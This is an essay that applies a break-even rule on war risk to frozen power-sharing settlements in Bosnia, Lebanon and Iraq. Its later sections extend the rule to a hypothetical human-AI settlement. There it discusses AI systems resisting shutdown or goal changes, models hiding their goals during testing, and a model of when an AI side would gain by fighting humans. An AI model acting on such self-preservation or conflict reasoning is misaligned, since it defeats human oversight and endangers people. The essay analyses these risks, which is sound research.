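These increases are large relative to the usual risk of war. A country that has kept the peace for five years faces a risk of about 1.1 percent a year, or a 28 percent chance of war within 30 years. Adding 1.4 points to the annual risk would raise that chance to about 54 percent, and adding 0.5 points would raise it to about 39 percent. Someone who defends the freeze on these terms has to believe that reform would increase the risk by at least that much.

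### How weak the inputs are

Both figures for $L$ are weak measures of the freeze, because Salti's combines the effects of deadlock and war, and the World Bank has not published the method behind its figure. There is no estimate of $L$ for Bosnia or Iraq.

The estimates of $C$ are somewhat better, but the 20- and 25-year periods are assumptions. *Ethnic Conflicts, Civil War and Economic Growth* cites earlier work that puts the loss from five years of civil war at between 7 and 22 percent of income per head. Over 20 years that would give a $C$ of 1.4 to 4.4. *Estimating the Effects of Syrian Civil War* (2022) treats that war as a temporary shock and puts income only about 12 percent below its synthetic control in the last year of the data. This is hard to believe, because the World Bank estimates that Syria's GDP fell by more than half between 2010 and 2020, far more than its population did.

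The effect of reform on the war hazard is the weakest input, since nobody has estimated it and even its sign is uncertain. If $C$ is between 1.4 and 9.5 and $L$ is between zero and 9 percent, the break-even hazard is between zero and 6.4 points. We can't use the rule to decide whether Bosnia or Lebanon should reform, but it can help us work out what someone must believe to hold a given view.

### Changing one assumption at a time

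The basic rule treats a loss 20 years from now as equal to a loss today, ignores deaths, and assumes that reform removes the whole yearly loss. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption in turn.

| Assumption | $L$ = 5%, cheaper war | $L$ = 5%, costlier war | $L$ = 9%, cheaper war | $L$ = 9%, costlier war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 1.9 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
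| Deaths valued separately | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Reform removes half the loss | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Discounting favours reform, because much of the damage from a war comes years after it starts. The 3 percent is the discount rate minus the growth rate, since the losses are shares of a growing economy. If a war takes a share $\ell$ of income for $D$ years, its discounted cost is

$$C=\ell\sum_{t=0}^{D-1}\frac{1}{1.03^{\,t}},$$

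which comes to 2.7 years of GDP for the cheaper war and 6.8 for the costlier one.

Including the value of lives lost raises the estimated cost of war, which strengthens the case for keeping the freeze. If a war kills a share $m$ of the population and each life is valued at $v$ times yearly income per head, the deaths add $m\times v$ years of GDP to the cost. Economists often set $v$ at around 100 for poorer countries. The Bosnian war killed about 2 percent of the population, which adds two years of GDP. The war against Islamic State killed about 0.2 percent of Iraqis, based on documented civilian deaths, which adds 0.2 years.

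Injury and trauma would add to the losses from a war. *Ethnic Conflicts, Civil War and Economic Growth* says the Yugoslav wars left 33 percent of the population with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. But it cites a study of people who had been through combat, torture, siege or displacement, so the share of the whole population was probably lower.

A reform that removes only half the loss is worth trying only if it carries at most half the risk of war that would be acceptable for a reform that removed all of it. This matters because a new constitution would not by itself repair a power station or replace a party's appointees.

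A loss that compounds matters far more than any of these. Suppose that each year of freezing lowers income by a share $d$ in that year and every later one. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the lasting cost of one more frozen year is about $34d$. A growth loss of 0.15 percentage points is then as bad as a level loss of 5 percent. With a growth loss of half a point, one more frozen year costs 17 percent of GDP, and the break-even hazard rises to 6.4 points for the cheaper war and 2.5 for the costlier one. This assumes that income never catches up after reform, which is probably too pessimistic. Still, none of the methods used on these countries can detect a growth loss as small as 0.15 points, so it may be impossible to measure the most important number in the calculation.

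The danger of reform may also be temporary. The basic rule assumes that the higher risk lasts as long as the new rules do, but the most dangerous time might be the year or two in which people argue over them. If reform carries a single chance $q$ of war and the risk then returns to normal, we should compare $q\times C$ with all the income that reform would save. Over 30 years, with $L$ at 5 percent and discounting as before, reform is worth it unless $q$ is above 38 percent for the cheaper war or 15 percent for the costlier one. Few people who lived through the siege of Sarajevo would accept a 15 percent chance of another war in exchange for a higher income, and refusing would be reasonable. Most people would give up a good deal more income than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of disaster, and this comparison leaves that out.

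### When stagnation raises the risk of war

So far the risk under the frozen settlement has stayed constant. Now suppose that reform adds $a$ to the hazard and stagnation adds $s$. Freezing is worth its price only if

$$L<(a-s)\times C.$$

Suppose a reform adds 2 points to the risk of war and a freeze costs 5 percent of GDP. If stagnation adds no risk, freezing is the better choice for both kinds of war. Reform becomes the better choice once stagnation adds more than 0.6 points for the cheaper war, or 1.5 points for the costlier one. If stagnation adds 0.05 points for each year the settlement stays frozen, this takes about 11 years for the cheaper war and 29 for the costlier one.

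When $s$ is larger than $a$, the frozen country is both poorer and more likely to go to war, so there is no trade-off. A higher estimate of the cost of war then strengthens the case for reform, whereas under the basic rule it strengthens the case for the freeze.

James Fearon and David Laitin's 2003 study of civil wars since 1945 found that $1,000 less income per head, in 1985 dollars, was associated with about 41 percent higher odds of war breaking out in a given year. For a country with an income of $5,000 per head and a 1.1 percent annual risk of war, losing 9 percent of income would add only about 0.2 percentage points to that risk. If slow growth left income a quarter lower, the risk would rise by about 0.6 points, roughly enough to reverse the answer for the cheaper war. The link may not be causal, since countries at risk of war also attract less investment.

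### Does power-sharing have a shelf life?

O'Driscoll and Costantini (2023) argue in *Conflict Mitigation versus Governance* that the balance changes with time. They say muhasasa was extremely valuable for bringing Iraq's parties into one government after 2003, when trust between communities was very low, but that it has since failed to meet people's needs. Each government starts by dividing up posts, without a common programme, so it rarely plans for electricity or water beyond its own term. In their view, the unmet needs grow until they outweigh the benefit of keeping the peace.

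Most of their argument concerns a rising $L$ in the rule. In the example above, with the cheaper war and a reform that adds 2 points of risk, the freeze stops being worthwhile when $L$ passes 7 percent of GDP. But they also point to violence that the system now produces, above all the killing of protesters in 2019, which suggests that $p_{\text{frozen}}$ is rising too. Their argument that the freeze has a shelf life is plausible, but they measure neither quantity and so cannot estimate when it ends.

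The first half of their case is also open to doubt. Two wars broke out in Iraq under muhasasa. Muhasasa may have prevented something worse, but that is hard to show. One piece of evidence that it did is that Nuri al-Maliki, who had been concentrating power in his own hands, won the 2014 election but could not form a government because the other parties refused to support him.

John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary are the best-known defenders of Iraq's constitution. In a 2007 article they described it as liberal consociation, which shares power among whichever parties voters choose, rather than corporate consociation, which reserves offices for named groups. The constitution doesn't reserve the top offices for any group, and it lets provinces decide whether to form regions. McGarry and O'Leary also argue that leaders in a deeply divided country cannot reach an agreement without power-sharing,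 so it makes little sense to compare Iraq with a united country that its leaders would never have agreed to create. O'Leary advised the Kurdish leadership on the constitution, so he knew the bargaining closely but also had a stake in the result.

Their defence fits the text of the constitution better than it fits Iraqi politics. As O'Driscoll and Costantini point out, the parties settle the division of the top posts before anyone votes, so in practice the system is largely corporate. McGarry and O'Leary can reply that Iraq never built the institutions that would make the liberal version work. For example, Iraq has only one region, the Kurdistan Region, and they think a federation should have at least three, because with fewer, each negotiation becomes a contest that one side must lose.

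Some scholars of power-sharing would also allocate ministries by formula, as Northern Ireland does, to avoid long coalition talks. The largest party picks first, its seat total is then divided by two, and the party that now has the highest number picks next. This would save time but would not give the ministers a common programme. Northern Ireland has also gone without a full executive for a total of nearly ten years since 1999, because a formula can't stop a large party from walking out.

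Matthijs Bogaards draws the opposite lesson from the same constitution. In *Iraq's Constitution of 2005: The Case Against Consociationalism 'Light'*, he attributes part of Iraq's trouble to power-sharing that was too loose and too temporary. Firmer guarantees might have lowered the risk of war by making Sunni Arabs less afraid of being shut out. But such guarantees would also have been harder to remove, which might have raised the yearly loss. Whether that trade would be worthwhile depends on the same unknown numbers as before.

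McCulloch's *Consociational Power-Sharing Performance* (2020) finds a similar split across countries, with a strong record on ending large-scale violence and a weaker one on making decisions efficiently. O'Driscoll and Costantini caution that Iraq alone can't settle the case for or against consociation. They attribute some of its failure there to the United States, which left in 2011 before the parties had agreed on several parts of the constitution.

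### Who pays, and what can't be undone

The rule adds up gains and losses as if they all fell on one person, but the people who can block reform often gain from the freeze. Suppose the freeze lowers everyone's income by 5 percent but brings a party leader another 20 percent through jobs and contracts. He will oppose reform even if it carries no risk of war. He also has a reason to exaggerate that risk, so warnings from party leaders are poor evidence about $p_{\text{reform}}$.

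Power-sharing most harms the people it excludes. In *Iraq's informal consociationalism and its problems*, Dodge (2020) names exclusion and systematically sanctioned corruption as the main harms of the Iraqi system. Bosnia's rules bar the roughly 3.7 percent of people who belong to none of the three main peoples from running for the presidency, as well as Serbs in the Federation and Bosniaks in Republika Srpska. An equal right to stand for office has value even if it does not raise GDP.

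War also harms communities unequally. *20 years later, this is what Bosnians think about the Dayton peace* (Loizides, Morgan-Jones and Stefanovic, 2015) cites a count by a Sarajevo research centre, which found that about 82 percent of the civilians killed in the Bosnian war were Bosniaks. A national average of 2 percent therefore understates the harm another war might do to one community and overstates it for the others.

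The rule leaves out one advantage of waiting. A government that keeps the settlement this year can still change it next year, but nobody can undo a war. This is a reason to wait even when the estimates slightly favour reform, especially if better evidence might arrive soon. However, some of the losses from waiting are just as permanent. A couple who left Zenica for Munich at 25 and now have children in German schools are unlikely to move back if parliament amends the constitution.

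### How people judge the bargain

Bosnians never voted on Dayton. The University of Luxembourg's *Research project CONSENT BiH* describes three decades of deals among leaders that prevented a return to large-scale violence but failed to win broad democratic legitimacy. The closest thing to a referendum is a survey from June and July 2013. In *Citizen Endorsement of Contested Peace Settlements*, Morgan-Jones, Stefanovic and Loizides asked 1,007 people how they would vote if a referendum on Dayton were held that day. Overall, 47 percent said they would definitely or probably vote for it and 20 percent against. The table uses the weighted counts in the article.

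| Self-described identity | Respondents | For | Not sure | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serb | 303 | 65% | 22% | 4% |
| Bosniak | 491 | 40% | 25% | 27% |
| Croat | 78 | 33% | 36% | 23% |
| Bosnian, with no ethnic label | 55 | 31% | 27% | 42% |

In each of the three main groups, more people supported Dayton than opposed it. This result is reliable for Serbs and Bosniaks but not for Croats. The sample included only 78 Croats, so the 10-point lead for support among them has a margin of error of about 16 points. Among people who called themselves simply Bosnian, more opposed Dayton than supported it. This makes sense because Dayton gives them the least, but their group was also very small.

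Loizides and colleagues' newspaper-style summary of their survey puts the share who would have voted against at 28 percent. This must be a mistake, because the same summary gives 9, 22 and 26 percent for speakers of the three languages, and those can't average 28. The 20 percent in their article is the figure to use.

Support for Dayton depended partly on whether people felt they had a future where they lived. Those who did had 88 percent higher odds of giving a more favourable answer about Dayton, after allowing for ethnicity, income and wartime experience. Morgan-Jones and colleagues treat this feeling as a measure of security, but a person might also see no future in a town because the factory has closed. More educated people viewed Dayton less favourably.

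People could vote for Dayton without wanting it frozen. About two thirds of Serbs would also have backed independence for Republika Srpska, and 70 percent of Croats wanted an entity of their own, which 80 percent of Bosniaks opposed. Many people probably saw Dayton as their second choice, and as safer than letting another group get its first choice.

*Reforming Dayton* (Grbavac, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best later evidence, from a survey of 2,506 people between February and April 2025. The survey included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of reforms whose parts vary, so that researchers can estimate how much each part affects the choice. On average, people preferred the present form of power-sharing to majority rule, but only Serbs had a clear preference. The form of power-sharing mattered less to people than courts, compensation for war victims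 or how many others supported the package. All three peoples disliked the state of the courts to a similar degree.

Surprisingly, people cared more about whether a package had the support of at least half of all citizens, and especially of 90 percent, than about the details of power-sharing. That is encouraging, because a reform that nearly everyone accepts is unlikely to start a war. But if a country waits for 90 percent support before changing anything, a small minority of citizens could block reform instead of the politicians.

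A more recent poll shows how people can prefer Dayton to the alternatives and still think badly of the state. In a May 2026 telephone survey of 1,000 adults, 63.5 percent thought their lives were worse than five years earlier, according to bne IntelliNews' *Bosnians lose faith in government but support for EU membership stays strong* (2026). Institutions at every level scored little more than 2 out of 5. The published results include no question on Dayton, so they can't show whether support for it has fallen since 2013.

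Iraqis seem much more hostile to their system, but the evidence is weaker. O'Driscoll and Costantini ran two online surveys in the summer of 2021, with 8,786 and 6,100 respondents. Outside the Kurdistan Region, 87.4 percent wanted politics and ethnosectarian identity completely separate, against 45.9 percent inside it. They recruited respondents through the Facebook pages of three influencers and two media organisations, so the sample probably overrepresented people who were young, online and already fed up. The question also described an ideal, whereas the Bosnian one asked about an actual peace agreement. Many Bosnians who would vote for Dayton might also like ethnicity kept out of politics. The gap between the two parts of Iraq is more reliable than either percentage, and it fits the Bosnian pattern, since Kurds and Serbs both have a region of their own to lose.

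There seems to be no comparable survey for Lebanon.

### Keeping the guarantees but narrowing the vetoes

Reform looks riskier than it has to be when people treat majority rule as the only alternative to the present settlement. For Bosnia, Grbavac and colleagues recommend starting with the courts and civil service, which all three main groups want to improve, and leaving the most disputed parts of the constitution for later. They also suggest adding some liberal elements to the country's corporate system, so that people outside those groups could hold office while the groups keep their protection.

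The break-even rule favors small reforms. A court reform that saved 1 percent of GDP a year would be worth doing unless it raised the yearly risk of war by more than 0.3 percentage points for the cheaper war, or 0.1 for the costlier one. Appointing judges on merit seems unlikely to raise the risk that much unless one side believed the new courts would be used against it. That belief is common in Republika Srpska, so who appoints the judges matters as much as the savings.

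Vetoes can also become narrower without disappearing. In Belgium, three quarters of the members of one language group in parliament can suspend a bill they think would seriously harm relations between the communities. The government then has 30 days to propose a solution. A group that fears being outvoted gets time and attention, but it can't block a bill forever by refusing to discuss it. Bosnia's parties could keep an absolute veto over language, schools and the existence of the entities, and accept a similar power to delay bills on everything else.

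Bosnia has managed gradual change before. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, notes that besides merging its armies, the country created a joint border police, a state intelligence agency and a state investigation agency that has become a trusted institution. Foreign governments pushed for much of this, as they did for the army merger.

Another option is to write an expiry date, or sunset clause, into the settlement, though it is probably too late for these three countries. O'Driscoll and Costantini note that a sunset clause gives everyone a clear timetable, but that groups may become anxious as the date approaches. Somebody also has to agree to the clause, and McCulloch describes an "exit dilemma" in which the politicians who would have to begin the move away from power-sharing are the ones who benefit from it.

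Small reforms also produce evidence about the risk of war, for which nobody has a figure. If Bosnia narrowed one veto and saw no rise in threats, boycotts or arms purchases over the next few years, people could reasonably lower their estimate of how risky the next step would be. If Republika Srpska's leaders responded by withdrawing from the army or the courts, that would suggest a higher risk, and Bosnia could stop while it could still return to the existing arrangement.

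## Applying the measures to a frozen settlement between humans and AI

No settlement between humans and AI systems exists, so nobody has measured the harm a frozen one would do. The numbers in this debate come from models and invented examples. Counts of delayed decisions and failing institutions would carry over best from the work on Bosnia, Lebanon and Iraq. Lost income would be harder to estimate because there would be no comparison country. Emigration might be a poor measure because people might have nowhere to go, and rates of renewed war might not be measurable because a war between humans and AI might happen only once. Whether a freeze would be worth accepting depends mostly on whether it could end and whether the AI systems keep getting stronger in the meantime.

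### What such a settlement would look like

Suppose humans and advanced AI systems each hold powers that the other can't take away. Humans might control the courts and the electricity supply, while AI systems own the computers they run on and can refuse changes to their programming. If neither side can revise these terms alone, and joint attempts keep failing, the settlement is frozen in the same sense as Dayton.

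Current law treats AI systems as the property of the companies that make them, as Salib and Goldstein (2026) note in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Some recent proposals would change that. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AI systems legal personhood and ownership of the computing power they need and of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It would make these rights inalienable, like a person's right to bodily integrity, and so freeze the most important terms of the settlement from the start.

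*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that humans could give AI systems rights and still keep the power to switch them off, because courts already balance conflicting rights and follow set procedures before they take anything away. Similarly, a Belgian rule lets a language group delay a bill but not block it forever. A promise of a fair hearing would leave more room for later changes than a permanent right, but would protect an AI system less.

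### Which measures carry over

Lost income could be enormous. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers AI that raises economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10. A settlement that prevented this for 30 years would leave income at

$$\left(\frac{1.02}{1.10}\right)^{30}\approx 0.10$$

of what it could have been. But researchers couldn't test such a figure, because a worldwide settlement leaves no other country for comparison. With no donors, the smallest possible p-value in a placebo test is 1. If only some countries joined, the others could serve as donors, although AI research would probably affect them too.

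Income per head would also be hard to define. AI systems can be copied as easily as files, and it is unclear whether the copies would count as heads. If they don't, income per head could rise sharply while people receive little of the money. Household consumption would be a safer measure.

State capacity is easier to track. Researchers could count how many joint decisions are overdue, how often a shared safety board fails to meet, and how long it takes to replace an expired rule. Measures of results could mislead, because AI systems might keep hospitals and power stations running after the joint institutions had stopped making decisions. People might meanwhile forget how to run these services themselves, and regular drills without the AI systems would show whether they had. Expert ratings would be less useful than they are for Lebanon, since many experts would probably consult AI systems,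 which are a party to the settlement.

Emigration, the clearest warning sign in the three countries, would have no counterpart if the settlement covered the whole world. People would have nowhere to go, and no host country would keep records of them. They could still withdraw in part by avoiding services that AI systems run, but they would give up much less than emigrants do, so their withdrawal would be weaker evidence of how unhappy they are. Protests might be more informative than in Bosnia, because discontented people could not leave instead.

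The published rates at which war returns are no guide either. They come from dozens of civil wars, whereas humans and AI have never fought one and the first could be the last. Years of peace would provide little reassurance. After $T$ peaceful years, the data still can't rule out, at the usual 5 percent level, a constant hazard as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/T},$$

which is 9.5 percent a year when $T$ is 30. The true position would be worse, because peace with weak AI systems reveals little about peace with strong ones. And if a war would kill everyone who could record it, anyone still alive to consult the record will always find an unbroken peace.

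Researchers would have to study warning signs instead. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing AI models resisted attempts to change their goals. Repeating such tests every year would show a trend, but Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that models may hide their goals during testing.

### Salib and Goldstein's case for trade

Salib and Goldstein think the right legal settlement could prevent a war between humans and AI. They start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with goals that only partly match its owner's. If a system's goals overlap by 40 percent with those of the company that owns it, the company has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The first system can't achieve its goals once the company shuts it down, so it has reason to resist. The company or the government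 then has reason to strike first. The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by attacking no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a bare promise not to shut AI systems down would not solve the problem, because it gives one side roughly what it takes from the other. Humans would be tempted to withdraw the promise later, and the AI systems would expect that. But both sides gain from a contract. Humans might supply computing power in exchange for a cancer cure, and each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The prospect of many future deals would then make peace worth more to each side than victory. This would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which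 keeping the peace is each side's best choice as long as it expects the other to do the same.

There is still a second equilibrium in which both sides attack because each expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein reply that granting the rights would signal that humans intend to trade. Their argument also requires people to have something to sell. They invoke comparative advantage to argue that an AI that is better at everything still gains by leaving some work, such as maintaining server farms, to humans. But they accept that an all-powerful AI would have no need to trade and nothing to fear from a war.

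Enforcement is a harder problem. Salib and Goldstein argue that law matters because companies, judges and police mostly follow it. Their argument is convincing as long as human institutions are the stronger party. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) claims that humans will be unable to enforce any equilibrium once AGI surpasses their abilities. Bosnia had NATO troops and a High Representative from outside to uphold its settlement, but no outsider could guarantee a worldwide settlement with AI.

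### Fixed shares and shifting strength

In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war is certain to destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40 percent of the original resources to each side, so each would accept any division that gives it more than that.

The example can be extended to show what freezing the shares does. Let $p$ be the AI side's chance of winning, $d$ the share of resources that war destroys, $s$ the AI side's share under the settlement, and $b$ the value to each side of future trade, which war would end. The AI side gains by fighting when

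$$p(1-d)>s+b.$$

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), peace is likewise an equilibrium only while the AI expects to lose by fighting.

With equal shares, no trade and $d$ at 20 percent, the AI side gains by fighting if its chance of winning is above 62.5 percent. Humans gain by fighting if that chance is below 37.5 percent, so the early years could be dangerous too. If trade is worth another 20 percent of all resources to each side, the range in which neither side gains by fighting widens to between 12.5 and 87.5 percent.

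If the two sides can revise the shares, some peaceful division is always available in this example. When the AI side's chance of winning is 80 percent, any share for it between 64 and 84 percent leaves both sides better off than war, but an even split would leave the AI side worse off. The danger therefore comes from freezing the shares while relative strength shifts, as in Lebanon before 1975. But if shares can be revised and the AI side's chance of winning reaches 95 percent, humans could insist on only 4 percent of resources, so they might reasonably prefer fixed shares and a higher risk of war.

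The other solution is to stop the balance from shifting. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the right to improve or copy themselves, because either could make them much stronger very quickly. They would also deny AI systems full privacy, since wars are more likely when the two sides misjudge each other's strength. Relative strength is therefore the most important thing to measure. Auditors could count copies, measure computing power and test what the systems can do. As with Lebanon's census, whichever side stood to lose from an audit would have a reason to obstruct it.

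### How much delay is a safer future worth?

A freeze might still be worthwhile if it made disaster less likely. The best-known argument for accepting delay is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates that each second's delay in settling our part of the universe forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom assumes that those lives would be worth living and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs. On this argument, delay is worth accepting if it reduces the risk of disaster, because the opportunity will last for billions of years and any delay we could cause is tiny by comparison.

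If the future lasts $D$ years and each year is equally valuable, a delay of $t$ years loses a share $t/D$ of it. Cutting the risk of losing everything by $r$ saves a share $r$. The two are equal when

$$t=rD.$$

If $D$ is one billion years, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million".

The result changes completely with other assumptions about whose lives count.

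| Whose lives count | Delay worth one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|
| Everyone who could ever live, at equal weight | Over 10 million years |
| The same, if other civilisations might replace ours | Over 2.5 million years |
| Everyone, with value discounted at 3 percent a year | About 4 months |
| Only people alive today | About 5 months |

The second row uses a rough estimate from the research group Forethought, whose *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that preventing human extinction could be about 75 percent less valuable than it seems, because another species or an alien civilisation might eventually take our place. The third row shows how much depends on not discounting. Bostrom says his argument can accommodate some discounting, but 3 percent is clearly too much.

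The last row follows from the model in Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, could cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then lengthen the average life unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded

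$$1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%.$$

Waiting can still be better if safety research reduces the danger. Let $p_0$ be the initial risk, $\rho$ the yearly rate at which it falls, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ the death rates before and after a successful launch. The best delay is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{\rho}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+\rho)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, waiting isn't worthwhile at all. On this view, a frozen settlement has to keep making AI safer to justify its cost, so researchers should measure how fast the risk is falling as well as how long the peace has lasted.

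The 2026 paper doesn't refute the 2003 one. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy. The model also depends on AI to deliver the longer lives, and he accepts that a much longer delay could make sense if anti-ageing treatments arrived without AGI.

### When lost growth matters less than it seems

Jones asks how large a one-off risk of human extinction society should accept in return for growth of 10 percent a year instead of 2. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number $\gamma$. At $\gamma=1$, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, while at higher values each doubling adds less than the one before.

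| $\gamma$ | Acceptable risk for faster growth | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

These figures can also be used to compare a freeze with the risk of extinction. If a settlement held growth at 2 percent and $\gamma$ were 2, the lost income would be as bad as a 4.9 percent chance of extinction, so the freeze would be worth accepting if it prevented a larger risk. Even if the freeze meant giving up infinite income, this threshold would rise only to 7.1 percent.

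So a 90 percent loss of income could matter less than the loss of some new medicines. This suggests that researchers should track life expectancy more closely than GDP. It also suggests that a settlement would be better if it limited the power of AI systems but let them work on medicine, which would avoid much of the loss in both Jones's model and Bostrom's.

Jones stresses that his models can't settle whether to stop AI, and he made up some of the inputs. He treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, an assumption many people would reject. He also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) adds that option to the model in *'The AI Dilemma'*. In August 2025, Houlden reported a coding error, and with the corrected code a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

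### From frozen to locked in

Bostrom's 2003 argument favours only a temporary freeze. He defines an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. A settlement permanently frozen on bad terms could therefore itself be an existential disaster.

Forethought explains why this could happen. Political systems have kept changing partly because leaders die and can't fully control what their successors want. Advanced AI could remove both limits. A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in several places, and regularly reload the original to check that the working version had not drifted. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way. Humans and AI systems might too, but humans would need to be sure the enforcer was not secretly on the AI systems' side. Forethought's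 proposal relies on future methods for reading an AI's goals from its weights.

External shocks might also stop. Lebanon's settlement changed after wars, and Bosnia's changed mostly under foreign pressure. Forethought argues that a balance of power could last indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. Its *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* also describes how a short period of entrenchment could turn into a longer one.

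Bostrom's 2026 paper gives a similar warning about pauses in AI development. When one company pauses, a competitor eventually catches up and the pause ends. A strictly enforced worldwide ban stops development everywhere, so a ban meant to be temporary could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

Researchers may be able to measure lock-in before it is complete. Forethought adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society is locked in when uncertainty about its long-run form falls sharply. Researchers could ask forecasters every year how likely the settlement's main terms are to change within 50 years. If the estimates fell from 60 percent to 5 percent, that would be a warning, although nobody has a track record of forecasting over such long periods.

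### The break-even rule with invented numbers

The break-even rule compares the yearly cost of a freeze with the extra war risk that reform would bring. Suppose that a war would destroy everything of value and that we discount the future at 3 percent a year, net of growth. The war would then cost about 33 years of income. If the freeze costs 5 percent of income a year, it is worth keeping when reform would raise the yearly risk of war by more than 0.15 percentage points.

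Now add a yearly chance $k$ that the freeze becomes permanent, which would destroy a share $x$ of the future's value. Let $a$ be the yearly risk that reform adds and $s$ the risk that the freeze adds as strength shifts. With $L$ as the yearly loss and $C$ as the cost of war, freezing is worth its price only if

$$\frac{L}{C}+kx<a-s.$$

The table assumes that reform adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk.

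| Type of loss | Break-even rise in yearly risk | If strength stays constant | If the freeze adds 0.05 points more risk each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 0.15 points | Keep the freeze | Reform after 17 years |
| 1% yearly chance of losing half the future for good | 0.65 points | Keep the freeze | Reform after 7 years |

A small chance of permanence more than quadruples the break-even risk. If we don't discount at all, the possible permanent loss far outweighs the yearly loss of income, as in Bostrom's 2003 argument. A shifting balance of strength eventually reverses the answer in both rows. Forecasts could provide a rough estimate of $k$, and audits of relative strength would show whether $s$ was rising. The risk that reform adds would still be the hardest number to estimate, as it is in Bosnia.
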